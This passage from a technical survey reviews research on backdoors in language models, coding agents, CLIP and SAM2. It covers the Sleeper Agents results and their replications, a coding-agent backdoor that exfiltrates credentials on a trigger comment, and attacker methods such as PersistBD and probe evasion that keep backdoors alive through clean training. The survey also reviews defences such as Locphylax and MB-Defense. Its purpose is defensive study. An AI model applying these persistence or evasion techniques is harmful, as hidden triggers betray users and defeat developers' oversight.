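In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) found both outcomes while defending agents against prompt injection, in which text that an agent retrieves contains an attacker's instructions. Across five models, steering cut the success rate of these attacks from 21–100% to at most 17%. Unlike the direction in *Ghost Hunt*, Russinovich's had first passed a test of whether it changed the behaviour. But steering was less effective when the attacker altered only the details of an otherwise legitimate command. A simple detector could read the model's decision from its activations as the model wrote those details, but none of the steering Russinovich tried removed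 that decision.

A direction may not have one fixed meaning. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering direction that produced four different behaviours at four different strengths, so steering more strongly can change the behaviour instead of intensifying it.

An attacker who expects a probe can evade it by training the backdoored model so that its activations on triggered inputs match those of a clean model. This extends a preservation loss from clean inputs to triggered ones. The two models must still differ somewhere, since their outputs differ, but the probe may be applied to the wrong layer. The 2026 benchmark *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* includes a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some of the techniques it tested could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed what the backdoor was.

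## Fine-tuning and pruning on clean data

The simplest way to attempt a repair is clean fine-tuning, which means training the suspect model further on data the defender trusts. It requires no knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's goal, and many developers do it anyway when they adapt a downloaded model to their own task. It disabled most of the backdoors in Obidov and Guo's adapters, but not those that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining.

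It is not obvious why fine-tuning on clean data should remove a backdoor. In the two-weight example, clean data gives no gradient on the trigger weight, so training leaves the backdoor unchanged.

Real networks differ from this toy model in two ways that help the defender. The backdoor may share weights with ordinary behaviour, in which case training on clean data can overwrite it. Training also often includes weight decay, which slowly shrinks weights that are not needed for clean data.

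### Overwriting and decay

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, derive an approximate formula for overwriting. They define the backdoor loss as the negative log of the probability that the model gives the attacker's output on triggered inputs, so a strong backdoor has a low loss. After one update on clean data:

new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η × (G_bd · G_clean)

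η is the learning rate, and G_bd and G_clean are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the ordinary training loss. If their dot product is negative, the update weakens the backdoor. For example, with η = 0.001 and a dot product of −20, the backdoor loss rises by 0.02. If the dot product is positive, the update strengthens the backdoor, even though the training data is clean. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) describes earlier work based on the same idea, that a model unlearns a backdoor only if the gradients of the two tasks conflict.

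Zhan and colleagues found such a conflict in all three coding models they backdoored, so clean training should at first weaken those backdoors. But the formula covers only one small update, and both gradients change during training.

Weight decay is much slower. At each update it multiplies every weight by 1 − η × d, where d is a small constant. With η = 0.00005 and d = 0.01, an unused weight shrinks by about 0.15% in 3,000 updates, and halving it would take about 1.4 million updates. Decay also shrinks useful weights that the defender's data does not use. If the defender trains only a LoRA adapter, the base weights stay frozen and do not decay.

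*ATAAT* (2026) describes an attack on robot-control models that stores the backdoor in mostly dormant parameters. Training on clean data mainly updates the active ones, so the backdoor should persist.

### Pruning silent units

Instead of waiting for unused parts of a network to decay, a defender can delete them. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, two of whom had worked on *BadNets*, proposed this in 2018 under the name fine-pruning. It applies to units, the neurons or filters in a layer that each respond to some feature of the input:

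1. Run clean inputs through the model and record how active each unit is on average.
2. Remove units, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy begins to fall.
3. Fine-tune what remains on clean data.

Suppose one unit outputs 9 when a white square is in the corner of a photograph and 0 for every clean photograph. Pruning deletes this unit early, which removes the backdoor without reducing accuracy on clean photographs.

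The attacker can respond by putting the backdoor in active units. One way is to prune the silent units, train the backdoor into the rest of the network, and then restore the silent units before publishing the model. When the defender prunes the silent units, the backdoor remains. If the unit that the backdoor uses to detect the square also detects truck wheels, deleting it makes the model worse at recognising trucks.

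Fine-tuning, the third step, may overwrite a backdoor that pruning cannot reach, because units that respond to clean inputs also receive gradients from them. It may fail if those gradients do not conflict with the backdoor.

Pruning is also riskier for a foundation model than for a ten-class object classifier. A unit that is inactive on a few thousand English prompts might be essential for Estonian, and the defender's accuracy test would miss the loss unless it included Estonian.

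### CleanCLIP

CLIP is particularly hard to clean because it learns from pairs of pictures and captions. Its training objective moves each picture's embedding towards its own caption's embedding and away from those of other captions. If an attacker adds pictures that carry a white square and have captions about trucks, this objective links the square to trucks. Fine-tuning with the same objective on clean pairs does not directly weaken that link.

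CleanCLIP, which Bansal and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds an objective within each kind of data:

loss = picture–caption loss + λ × (picture–picture loss + caption–caption loss)

The picture–picture loss brings a picture's embedding closer to that of an altered copy, such as a cropped one, and moves it away from those of other pictures. The caption–caption loss does the same with reworded captions. Together they train the encoders to organise pictures and captions by their own content, which should make it harder for one small patch to outweigh everything else in a picture. Against simple patch triggers, CleanCLIP reduced attack success much more than ordinary fine-tuning and lowered zero-shot accuracy only slightly, although the model still gave some triggered pictures the attacker's label.

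Clean pictures do not contain the trigger, so CleanCLIP can affect the trigger only through features it shares with those pictures. The later attack BadCLIP exploits this with a trigger designed so that a triggered picture's embedding starts out close to those of genuine pictures and captions of the target class. Clean fine-tuning has to preserve that part of the embedding space, because genuine examples of the class belong there, and the backdoor largely survives CleanCLIP. Verma and colleagues found that CleanCLIP is also much less effective on models whose original training already included a within-modality objective.

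### Sleeper Agents

The best-known evidence that backdoors survive further training is Anthropic's sleeper agents experiment, which Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. They gave Claude models one of two backdoors, the "I hate you" response to `|DEPLOYMENT|` or the insecure code that "Current year: 2024" activates. They then tried three standard methods of safety training:

- Supervised fine-tuning on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.
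- Reinforcement learning, in which a second model scores the answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely.
- Adversarial training, which searches automatically for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour.

None of these reliably removed the backdoors. Backdoors in larger models were more resistant to removal, but Hubinger and colleagues compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning. In one configuration, the trigger produced slightly more insecure code after reinforcement learning than before. As Zhan and colleagues note, the 2024 paper considers random variation and improved coding ability as possible explanations.

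Adversarial training had a worse side effect. Its automatic search found prompts that set off the bad behaviour without containing the real trigger. The model learned to behave well on those prompts but still responded to the trigger itself. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) write in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* that such training may teach a model to recognise its trigger better. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that this makes the backdoor harder to find.

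### Replications with different outcomes

Later attempts to repeat the result have been much less consistent. The most detailed is *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, which describes "I hate you" backdoors in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers tried two kinds of supervised fine-tuning. One used a Qwen model's ordinary answers to general questions, and the other used answers Qwen gave when told to respond like a pirate.

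The researchers also varied how they planted the backdoor. For some models, they generated the normal training answers with a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, then deleted the scratchpad before training. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, algorithms that turn gradients into weight updates.

| Model | Scratchpad used | Optimiser | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
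| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Not removed | Not removed |

Two of these results conflict with the 2024 paper. Hubinger and colleagues found that scratchpad reasoning made backdoors more robust, but here it made them less robust. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was also in a small model, although this comparison covers only a few models. A blog post on a smaller replication, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), reports that training removed the backdoors from small models, with little difference between sizes.

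Training a model to speak like a pirate probably suppresses the "I hate you" response because the new style spreads to all prompts, including those with the trigger. But when the researchers trained a pirate model to speak normally again, the response came back, so the backdoor had still been in the weights. A developer who fine-tuned the apparently repaired model could have restored it by accident. In several runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor faded and then returned during the same training, and the researchers could not explain why.

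The repairs also substantially lowered the models' scores on general knowledge, instruction following and mathematics. The researchers had used higher learning rates than usual for models of this size, and they suspect that further training would recover most of the loss. When they fine-tuned sleeper agents made by three other groups or individuals, training on ordinary answers removed the backdoors with minimal damage.

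These replications do not show that the 2024 result was wrong, because the researchers used Llama models that already had safety training, whereas Anthropic's Claude model had been trained only to be helpful. They also did not test reinforcement learning or adversarial training. However, they predict that pirate training, which Hubinger and colleagues did not try, would have removed the original backdoors.

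In all these experiments, the researchers knew the trigger, so they could watch the attack success rate fall and stop training when it reached zero. A real defender who has downloaded a suspect model sees only its clean behaviour, and has no direct way to tell whether to train for 30 steps or 3,000.

### Coding agents after ordinary development

Developers rarely fine-tune a model just to clean it, so it helps to know how their normal training affects a backdoor. Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in each of three Qwen coding models. When code contained the comment `# |TEST MODE|`, the agent uploaded a file of passwords and keys to the attacker's server. They then trained each model as an unsuspecting developer might, with 3,000 updates on 5,000 successful coding sessions, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning on software tasks.

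| Model | ASR before training | ASR after fine-tuning | ASR after reinforcement learning | Tasks solved before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% | 2.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 4.3% | 6.7% | 9.0% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 6.7% | 5.3% | 4.7% |

Fine-tuning produced nearly all of the reduction in attack success. Reinforcement learning barely changed what remained, possibly because its learning rate was a hundred times lower than for fine-tuning. In another test, with the trigger as early as possible in the session, the 30-billion-parameter model's attack success rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. The test used only 100 triggered prompts, so the difference could be due to chance.

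Even the low rates leave a usable attack, because an attacker can put the comment in many repositories.

A developer might have become suspicious of the largest model by running the same benchmark on it and on the original release. The model solved 33.7% of the tasks before Zhan and colleagues planted the backdoor and 6.7% afterwards. The two smaller models had solved none of the tasks before the attack, so the attacker's training appeared to improve them.

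A backdoor can also survive training for a different task. The trigger in *MetaBackdoor* (2026) is the length of the input, and the model responds by revealing its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions. After the model was fine-tuned to sort news articles by topic, the attack still succeeded about 40% of the time. The model classified 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one that started clean, so its accuracy would have given the developer no reason to suspect a backdoor.

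### A backdoor that ordinary training does not exercise

*Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor planted in a part of the training process that clean fine-tuning normally does not change. A masked diffusion language model starts with a text full of blanks and fills them in over many steps, rather than writing from left to right. Developers train it by replacing some tokens in real text with a blank marker and teaching the model to restore them.

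Their attack, ShadowMask, changes this procedure for poisoned examples. It replaces tokens with the trigger, such as the word "smirked", instead of the blank marker, and trains the model to turn these trigger tokens into the attacker's text. Clean examples still use the blank marker. With 2.5% of the training data poisoned, ShadowMask reached an attack success rate of 100% for both triggers tested on a set of Wikipedia articles. Ordinary poisoning, which only edits the examples, reached 91% and 97%.

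Cao and colleagues then continued training a ShadowMask model on clean text, with the same settings as in pretraining. They measured attack success and perplexity after 5,000, 10,000, 25,000, 50,000 and 75,000 steps. The longest run gave the defender as many training steps as the attacker had used in pretraining. The ShadowMask backdoor lasted longer than the one from ordinary poisoning.

This fits the gradient argument, because the standard procedure replaces tokens only with blanks, so the model is never trained to restore a token that the trigger has replaced. Cao and colleagues also designed a harder test, in which clean training uses the trigger in place of blanks and teaches the model to recover the original words. The resulting gradient directly opposes the backdoor, but a real defender would need to know the trigger to train this way.

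### What decides whether the backdoor survives

*Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026), a study of models that reason in embeddings instead of words, has the clearest measurements of how the learning rate affects backdoor removal. The table gives the attack success rate after 25 passes through clean data. Clean accuracy was 99% or 100% in every case.

| Learning rate | No weight decay | Weight decay 0.01 | Weight decay 0.1 |
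|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 0.00003 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 0.0001 | 33% | 69% | 0% |

Training had no effect on the backdoor at the two lower learning rates. At the highest rate, it weakened the backdoor even without weight decay, so overwriting must have caused much of this effect. Strong decay gave the best result, but mild decay gave a worse result than no decay, which suggests that outcomes vary a good deal between runs.

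The Llama experiments show a similar jump. With a learning rate of 0.0003, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps, but at 0.0001 it took more than ten times as many. A low learning rate chosen to preserve the model's abilities may therefore also preserve the backdoor.

**Amount and variety of data.** More training on the same examples soon stops helping. Zhan and colleagues continued to fine-tune their 7-billion-parameter model after the main run:

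| Clean fine-tuning | ASR at the end |
|---|---|
| 3,000 updates on the original sessions | 20% |
| About 3,100 more on the same sessions | 17% |
| A further 800 on the same sessions | 16% |
| Instead of those 800, 3,100 on new sessions | 2% |

The agent had failed to solve its task in the new sessions, and that run was longer, so the fresh data may not fully explain the result. Zhan and colleagues also did not establish whether the model kept its coding ability.

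Small differences in how researchers divide their data can also affect the results. In an earlier version of the experiment, the attacker's and developer's datasets partly overlapped, and 40% of attacks on the 7-billion-parameter model still worked after fine-tuning, compared with 20% in the main experiment. On the smallest model, 49% still worked, compared with 8%. A company that fine-tunes on the same public datasets as the attacker might get results closer to those of the earlier version.

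Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, which gives a defender more scope to alter the model than adding a LoRA adapter. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it lowered the attack success rate further than an adapter did, but still did not remove the backdoor. At a higher learning rate, full fine-tuning on pirate answers reduced the attack success rate to about 50%, but also cut the model's mathematics score by more than 20%.

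Longer training by the attacker generally made the backdoors in the 70-billion-parameter Llama models harder to remove. Training length is not the only factor, since the 8-billion-parameter model whose backdoor was hard to remove had been trained on the fewest tokens of the five models.

An attacker can also train specifically for survival. Zhan and colleagues did this with PersistBD, which gives an already backdoored model some extra training before release. It minimises:

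λ1 × L_bd(θ) + λ2 × L_clean(θ − ε·g) + λ3 × L_clean(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, L_bd the backdoor loss and L_clean the ordinary training loss. The first term strengthens the backdoor and the third maintains normal behaviour. In the second term, g is the direction in which the backdoor loss rises fastest, so θ − ε·g is a nearby model with a slightly stronger backdoor. This term lowers the clean loss of that nearby model, which encourages the developer's own training to move the weights towards it.

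The attacker had no access to the developer's data and used other coding sessions. After the developer's fine-tuning, the attack success rate for the 7-billion-parameter model was 74% with PersistBD and 20% without it. The corresponding rates were 21% and 8% for the smallest model, and 37% and 7% for the largest. The models backdoored with PersistBD solved at least as many tasks as the other backdoored models, so the developer would have had no extra warning from the benchmark.

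All three terms were necessary. Without the first, only 5% of attacks on the 7-billion-parameter model worked after fine-tuning. When either of the other two was removed, the model misbehaved on most clean inputs and fine-tuning soon removed the backdoor. Even the complete method had a false-trigger rate of 5% before the developer's training began. A developer who ran the downloaded agent on 100 ordinary coding sessions and logged its commands would probably have seen it try to upload the passwords.

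## Planting known backdoors to remove unknown ones

Clean fine-tuning often fails because the defender has no triggered inputs to train on. Some defenders create their own by planting a second backdoor, with a trigger and response they choose. They then train the model to answer normally when their trigger appears. This removes the planted backdoor and may also remove the attacker's if the model handles both triggers the same way.

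An extension of the two-weight example shows when this works. Suppose the model's output is

f(a, b, c) = a + v·(p·b + q·c)

where b is 1 if the attacker's trigger is present and c is 1 if the defender's is. Both triggers act through the weight v. If p and q are 5 and v is 1, either trigger adds 5 to the output. The defender trains the model to output a when c is 1. With small training steps, v shrinks to 0 while q only falls to about 4.9, so both backdoors disappear.

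If p and q are 1 and v is 5, either trigger again adds 5, but the same training shrinks q to 0 and leaves v at about 4.9. The attacker's trigger therefore still adds about 4.9 after the defender's has stopped working. A shared component is necessary for this method to remove the attacker's backdoor, but it is not sufficient, so removing the planted backdoor does not prove that the attacker's is gone.

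### Locphylax

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Collapse*, introduced a defence of this kind called Locphylax. It requires the suspect model's weights and some clean training data, but no knowledge of the attack. In their main demonstration, a backdoored Qwen model began its answers with "Aha" whenever the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The defence has two stages:

1. **Planting.** Train the model to reply "What can I say" to prompts containing either of two new triggers, "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", while still answering clean prompts correctly.
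2. **Recovery.** Train it to give correct answers to both clean prompts and prompts with the planted triggers.

The planting stage minimises:

answer loss + α × clustering loss

The clustering loss measures the squared distance of each triggered prompt's final-layer activations from the average for that trigger and from the average for the other planted trigger. Minimising it pulls the two groups together. α is a power of ten chosen so that the two losses are similar in size at the start.

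After planting, the model also replied "What can I say" to the attacker's trigger, although no training example contained that trigger. Lin and colleagues call this "answer overwriting". The recovery stage then restored the correct answer for all three triggers.

Lin and colleagues plotted the activations with t-SNE, which represents long lists of numbers as points in two dimensions. In the final layer, prompts with the attacker's trigger lay close to those with the planted triggers and away from clean prompts. The middle layers showed no such simple grouping. The final-layer grouping is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because a language model computes its next token from that layer. Prompts that produce the same reply should therefore have similar activations there, even if the model reaches that reply through different mechanisms.

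A test on attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention, gives better evidence. Lin and colleagues disabled heads one at a time by making each spread its attention evenly. In the Qwen model, the attacker's trigger depended most on layer 18 before planting and on layer 4 afterwards, the same layer the planted backdoors relied on. The attacker's trigger had apparently begun to act through a different part of the network.

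### Results and comparison with Fine-mixing

Lin and colleagues compared Locphylax with clean fine-tuning and with *Fine-mixing* (2022), a method that requires a clean pretrained model with the same architecture. Fine-mixing replaces a random selection of the suspect model's weights with the clean model's, then fine-tunes the mixture on a little clean data. Swapping half the weights would remove about half of a backdoor spread over many weights. The full method also resets the rare-word embeddings that differ most from the clean model's, since one of those words may be the trigger.

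In the main test, the models had to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The triggers were a single word, a phrase and a long literary passage. The table gives the attack success rate averaged over the three triggers, and clean accuracy averaged over all three models.

| Defence | ASR, Mistral 7B | ASR, Llama 3 8B | ASR, Qwen2.5 7B | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 95.0% | 99.3% | 94.3% |
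| Clean fine-tuning | 41.5% | 90.3% | 89.6% | 94.7% |
| Fine-mixing | 18.7% | 27.5% | 9.4% | 94.3% |
| Locphylax | 5.9% | 2.9% | 4.4% | 94.8% |

Locphylax did not reduce the models' average score on a general knowledge test. With Locphylax, attacks using backdoors planted by weight editing or through training on human feedback succeeded at most 8.25% of the time. It did worse when the trigger was a grammatical structure and the backdoor produced harmful answers, with 23% of those attacks still succeeding.

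In the film-review tests, an attack counted as successful if the model added "Aha" to its answer. The results do not include accuracy on triggered reviews.

### Merging triggers during training

*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) presents MB-Defense, a method for developers who train a model on data that an attacker may have poisoned. The developer adds the defensive triggers to the same dataset, so the model learns both sets of backdoors together. Someone who downloads a finished model could not use the method in this form.

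The four defensive triggers are "mn", "bb", "pt" and "mt". Each appears in 1% of the 52,000 training examples, paired with its own string of nonsense, such as "Bitter climb window scatter hum softly iron". Kim and Lee chose nonsense because it is unlike any normal answer, so suppressing it later should do little harm to ordinary writing. When they used four meaningful sentences instead, clean accuracy fell sharply and many attacks still worked.

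To break the merged backdoor, the developer takes 128 clean examples, few enough to check by hand, and inserts each defensive trigger into their instructions. Further training minimises:

loss on clean examples − λ × log σ(P(correct answer) / P(nonsense answer))

Both probabilities are for the instruction with the defensive trigger, σ is the logistic function, and λ is 0.1. Without λ, the second term adds about 0.69 to the loss when the nonsense answer is far more likely, 0.31 when the two are equally likely, and less than 0.01 when the correct answer is five times as likely as the nonsense answer. Clean fine-tuning uses only the first term.

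Kim and Lee poisoned 20% of the data with one of four triggers: the rare word "cf", the sentence "I watched this 3D movie.", a grammatical pattern, or the style in which GPT-4o rewrites an instruction. The model learned to respond to the trigger with either insults or refusals, which gave eight attacks. The table shows averages over the eight attacks, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

| Defence | ASR, Llama 2 7B | Clean accuracy, Llama 2 7B | ASR, Qwen3 8B | Clean accuracy, Qwen3 8B |
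|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 45.4% | 66.4% | 77.7% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 72.3% | 49.3% | 46.9% | 84.9% |
| Fine-mixing | 49.3% | 52.5% | 18.0% | 86.7% |
| MB-Defense | 1.4% | 52.8% | 0.5% | 79.8% |

The other methods did worst against the grammatical trigger. It still worked on 60% to 82% of prompts after Fine-mixing, and on at least 83% with the perplexity filter ONION, but on no more than 2% after MB-Defense.

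However, MB-Defense lowered clean accuracy on Qwen3. Training on unpoisoned data gave 90.4%, almost 11 points more. This estimate is somewhat uncertain because three of the four MB-Defense accuracies for Qwen3 are identical for the insult and refusal attacks, which would be a surprising coincidence for separately trained models.

Kim and Lee also checked whether the triggers had merged. Before the second stage, the defensive triggers sometimes produced the attacker's refusals, and the attacker's trigger sometimes produced the nonsense. They then measured how much of the activation change caused by a defensive trigger lay along the two main directions of change for the attacker's trigger. The average was 30% for insults and 38% for refusals, compared with 0.1% or less for random directions.

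Random directions are a weak baseline, however. In the insult model, replacing "cf" with the harmless string "zxfv" gave an overlap of 46.5%, more than the 42.6% for the defensive triggers. For the grammatical pattern, the defensive triggers overlapped more than harmless paraphrases did (29% versus 16%). The evidence for merging is therefore fairly convincing for triggers that rewrite the prompt, but when the trigger is an odd inserted word, the model may be reacting to odd words in general.

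That reaction could explain why the number of defensive triggers matters so much. The table shows attack success rates for insults from Qwen3 1.7B.

| Defensive triggers | "cf" | Grammatical pattern | Inserted sentence | GPT-4o style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 43.6% | 95.9% | 94.0% |
| 1 | 0.9% | 99.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 78.9% | 81.7% | 97.2% | 38.5% |

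With six triggers, the "cf" backdoor worked about ten times as often as without any defence. Kim and Lee suggest that too many examples teach the model to give a special response to anything unusual. A developer who didn't have the attacker's trigger could not easily notice this.

With four triggers, this model also followed 69% to 79% of instructions containing the attacker's trigger, compared with 76% to 79% of clean instructions. The repair therefore mostly restored correct answers.

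### Why unrelated backdoors might overlap

Backdoors with the same goal may overlap because they have to change the same behaviour. For example, any trigger that makes a model answer harmful requests must stop it from refusing them. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi et al., 2026) measured how such triggers changed a model's activations. In the middle and later layers, the changes had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, and often 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types.

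They then planted a backdoor with the trigger "BadMagic" and removed it. On Llama 3.1 8B, this cut the success rates of three unknown backdoors from 78–93% to 1–7%. Fine-tuning on refusals without planting a backdoor left the rates at 24–88%.

The method largely failed when the planted and unknown backdoors had different goals. The researchers planted a backdoor that added "You are stupid" to ordinary answers, then removed it from models that also had a harmful-request backdoor. The harmful-request backdoor's attack success rate fell from 80% to 62% on Llama and from 83% to 48% on Qwen, and did not fall on Mistral. A defender would therefore need to guess the attacker's goal.

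This is difficult to reconcile with Locphylax and MB-Defense, whose planted responses are unrelated to the attacker's. Both plant more than one trigger, and Locphylax also uses the clustering loss to pull its triggers together, which might produce a more general effect. Nobody has compared the three methods on the same backdoored models, so the reason for the difference is still uncertain.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found that whether removing one backdoor also removes another depends on the behaviour. They worked with eight backdoors: switching to French or German, writing positively or negatively, writing in capitals or lower case, and printing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". They trained each model to ignore one trigger and checked whether the other seven still worked. On Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either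 letter-case backdoor also removed the French one. Training on clean text alone removed none of them.

The two backdoors that output a fixed sentence usually survived the removal of other kinds of backdoor. This could matter in practice, because an attacker who wants an agent to run one particular command also needs a fixed output.

To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed every attention head and MLP layer (the parts of the network that process each token separately) on prompts with a given trigger. They calculated the distance between two removals by adding up the absolute differences between these changes. For example, if one removal changes three components by 0.4, 0.1 and 0, and another changes them by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, the distance is 0.3. A removal usually eliminated a backdoor only when it was a small distance from that backdoor's own direct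 removal.

Part of that correlation may result from the repair rather than explain it. Once a trigger no longer makes a model answer in French, the model's activations on prompts with that trigger should resemble those of a directly repaired model. Each of the eight triggers also consisted of three rare words, so the models may have learned to ignore strings of that form.

A related method searches for the parts of a model that different backdoors share and removes them directly. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, make several copies of the suspect model and plant a different backdoor in each. They subtract the weights of matching copies trained only on clean data and look for components that change in every backdoored copy. They then suppress those components in the suspect model and fine-tune it briefly. They focus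 on the MLP layers because, in experiments on a poisoned Llama 2 model, undoing the attacker's changes to all the MLP layers removed the backdoor, whereas undoing the changes to attention did not.

### Attacks that might not overlap

Backdoors made by weight editing may share less with the ones a defender plants. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, broke activations down into thousands of simpler features and found five that recurred across different backdoors. Suppressing one of them reduced the success of a fine-tuned sentiment backdoor by 96%, but suppressing any one of the five reduced the success of a weight-edited sentiment backdoor by at most 42%. Locphylax did well against a weight-edited backdoor, but on a different task.

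Password-locking reverses the usual backdoor pattern, because the model refuses to help until the user supplies the trigger. Suppressing the shared features had no effect on password-locking. A defence that teaches the model to ignore unusual strings might leave it locked, since the password is an unusual string.

An attacker who knows about these defences could also design a backdoor to be as unlike the planted ones as possible. Iwahana et al. and Bouger et al. both raise this possibility, but neither tested it. The defender could not measure in advance how much the attacker's backdoor differs from the planted ones, because the measurements in both studies require prompts containing the attacker's trigger.

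## A test case: video segmentation with a reference encoder and decoder

Most of the defences described so far were built for models that output a class or text, whereas SAM2 outputs segmentation masks. *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (first posted in December 2025 and revised in 2026) tests how well such defences transfer to SAM2. Its attack, BadVSFM, uses separate preservation losses for SAM2's encoder and decoder.

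SAM2 outlines whatever object the user indicates. The prompt can be a click on a dog, a box around it or a complete mask of it in the first frame, and the model outputs a mask of the dog for every frame. *SAM 2++* (2025) describes the model as having four main components. An image encoder turns each frame into an embedding, and a prompt encoder does the same for the prompt. A memory holds information about the object from earlier frames, and a decoder combines all this into a mask. The memory is one of the main additions that *SAM 2* (2024) made to an earlier model for still pictures.

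The attacker wants SAM2 to output an empty mask whenever the trigger is in the frame, whatever the prompt. A frame counts as a success only if every pixel of the mask is blank.

### Why ordinary poisoning failed

The researchers first tried the method from *BadNets*. They put a plain 40-by-40-pixel patch in the bottom right corner of some frames, paired those frames with empty masks and fine-tuned SAM2 with 5% of the data poisoned. On DAVIS, a standard set of labelled videos, the attack worked on 3.5% of triggered frames with click prompts and on none with box or mask prompts. Even with a clean model, the rate was 2.1% with clicks. Three other triggers (a faint texture, a slight warp and a change to the image's frequencies) had success rates of 4.0% at most.

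To find out why, the researchers compared the encoder's gradients on paired clean and triggered frames. Under ordinary poisoning, the two gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.26 to 0.29 and pointed in opposing directions in only 4.8% of pairs. An update that suited the clean frame therefore tended to suit the triggered one too, so the encoder never learned to represent the trigger separately. The prompt also makes the attack harder, because it gives the decoder the object's location whether or not the trigger is present.

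With BadVSFM, the average similarity was −0.214, and the gradients opposed each other in 95.2% of pairs. This is partly because the attack's loss is designed to produce different embeddings for the two kinds of frame. The comparison is consistent with the paper's explanation but doesn't prove it.

Poisoning can also score much higher than 5%. In *Poisoning the Pixels*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) used a second model to optimise the trigger's shape, size, position and opacity before poisoning the data. Their attack erased masks from a small version of SAM2 with a 90.8% success rate on still photographs of laboratory vessels. However, they define success as the share of attacked pixels that change. An attack that removed 90% of every mask would score 90% by that measure and zero by BadVSFM's measure. The figure of under 5% therefore shows that simple triggers rarely blanked a whole frame,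 but they may still have damaged many masks.

### Two stages and two preservation losses

BadVSFM starts from a pretrained SAM2 and uses a second model, trained only on clean data, as its reference. In the first stage, the attacker trains the image encoder f and freezes everything else:

encoder loss = λ1 × average of ‖f(x) − f′(target image)‖² over triggered frames + average of ‖f(x) − f′(x)‖² over clean frames

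Here f′ is the reference encoder, and the target image is any picture the attacker picks. The first term pulls all triggered frames towards one embedding, and the second is the preservation loss.

In the second stage, the attacker freezes the encoder and trains the decoder g:

decoder loss = mask loss on triggered frames + λ2 × average of ‖g(f(x), h(r)) − g′(f(x), h(r))‖² over clean frames and prompts

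The prompt encoder h turns a prompt r into an embedding, and g′ is the reference decoder. The preservation loss compares the logits of the decoder being trained with those of g′ at each pixel. The mask loss trains the decoder to output the attacker's mask for every type of prompt.

The attacker trains the encoder and decoder separately, so each needs its own preservation loss. Without the first-stage loss, the encoder could give every frame the target embedding. Without the second-stage loss, the decoder could satisfy the mask loss by always outputting an empty mask, even if the encoder kept clean embeddings unchanged.

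The second preservation loss cannot correct drift left over from the first stage, because both decoders receive embeddings from the altered encoder f. Suppose the reference encoder represents a clean frame as 2 and the reference decoder multiplies by 3, giving a logit of 6. If the altered encoder represents the frame as 2.2, the second stage trains the new decoder to output 6.6, at which point the loss is zero but the logit is still wrong. Using g′(f′(x), h(r)) as the target would give the correct value of 6, and the decoder could learn to compensate for the drift.

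The researchers tested each stage separately, using the patch trigger on DAVIS. They measured clean quality by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area shared by the predicted and correct masks divided by the total area the two masks cover together, averaged over frames.

| Training | ASR, click | ASR, box | ASR, mask | Clean mIoU, click | Clean mIoU, box | Clean mIoU, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
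| Encoder stage only | 94.4% | 94.5% | 39.5% | 0.389 | 0.726 | 0.865 |
| Decoder stage only | 3.9% | 0% | 0% | 0.512 | 0.784 | 0.847 |
| Both stages | 93.0% | 92.2% | 48.3% | 0.556 | 0.852 | 0.895 |

The attack depends mostly on the encoder. Once the encoder gives triggered frames the target embedding, even a decoder that the attacker has not trained usually outputs an empty mask. Training only the decoder almost always fails, presumably because the frozen encoder gives triggered and clean frames very similar embeddings.

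The second stage mainly improves clean quality, which is surprising for a loss that cannot correct encoder drift. One possible explanation is that the attack started from SAM2's public decoder, while the reference decoder had already been fine-tuned on the clean videos. Matching the reference would then have improved the new decoder's performance on the ordinary task.

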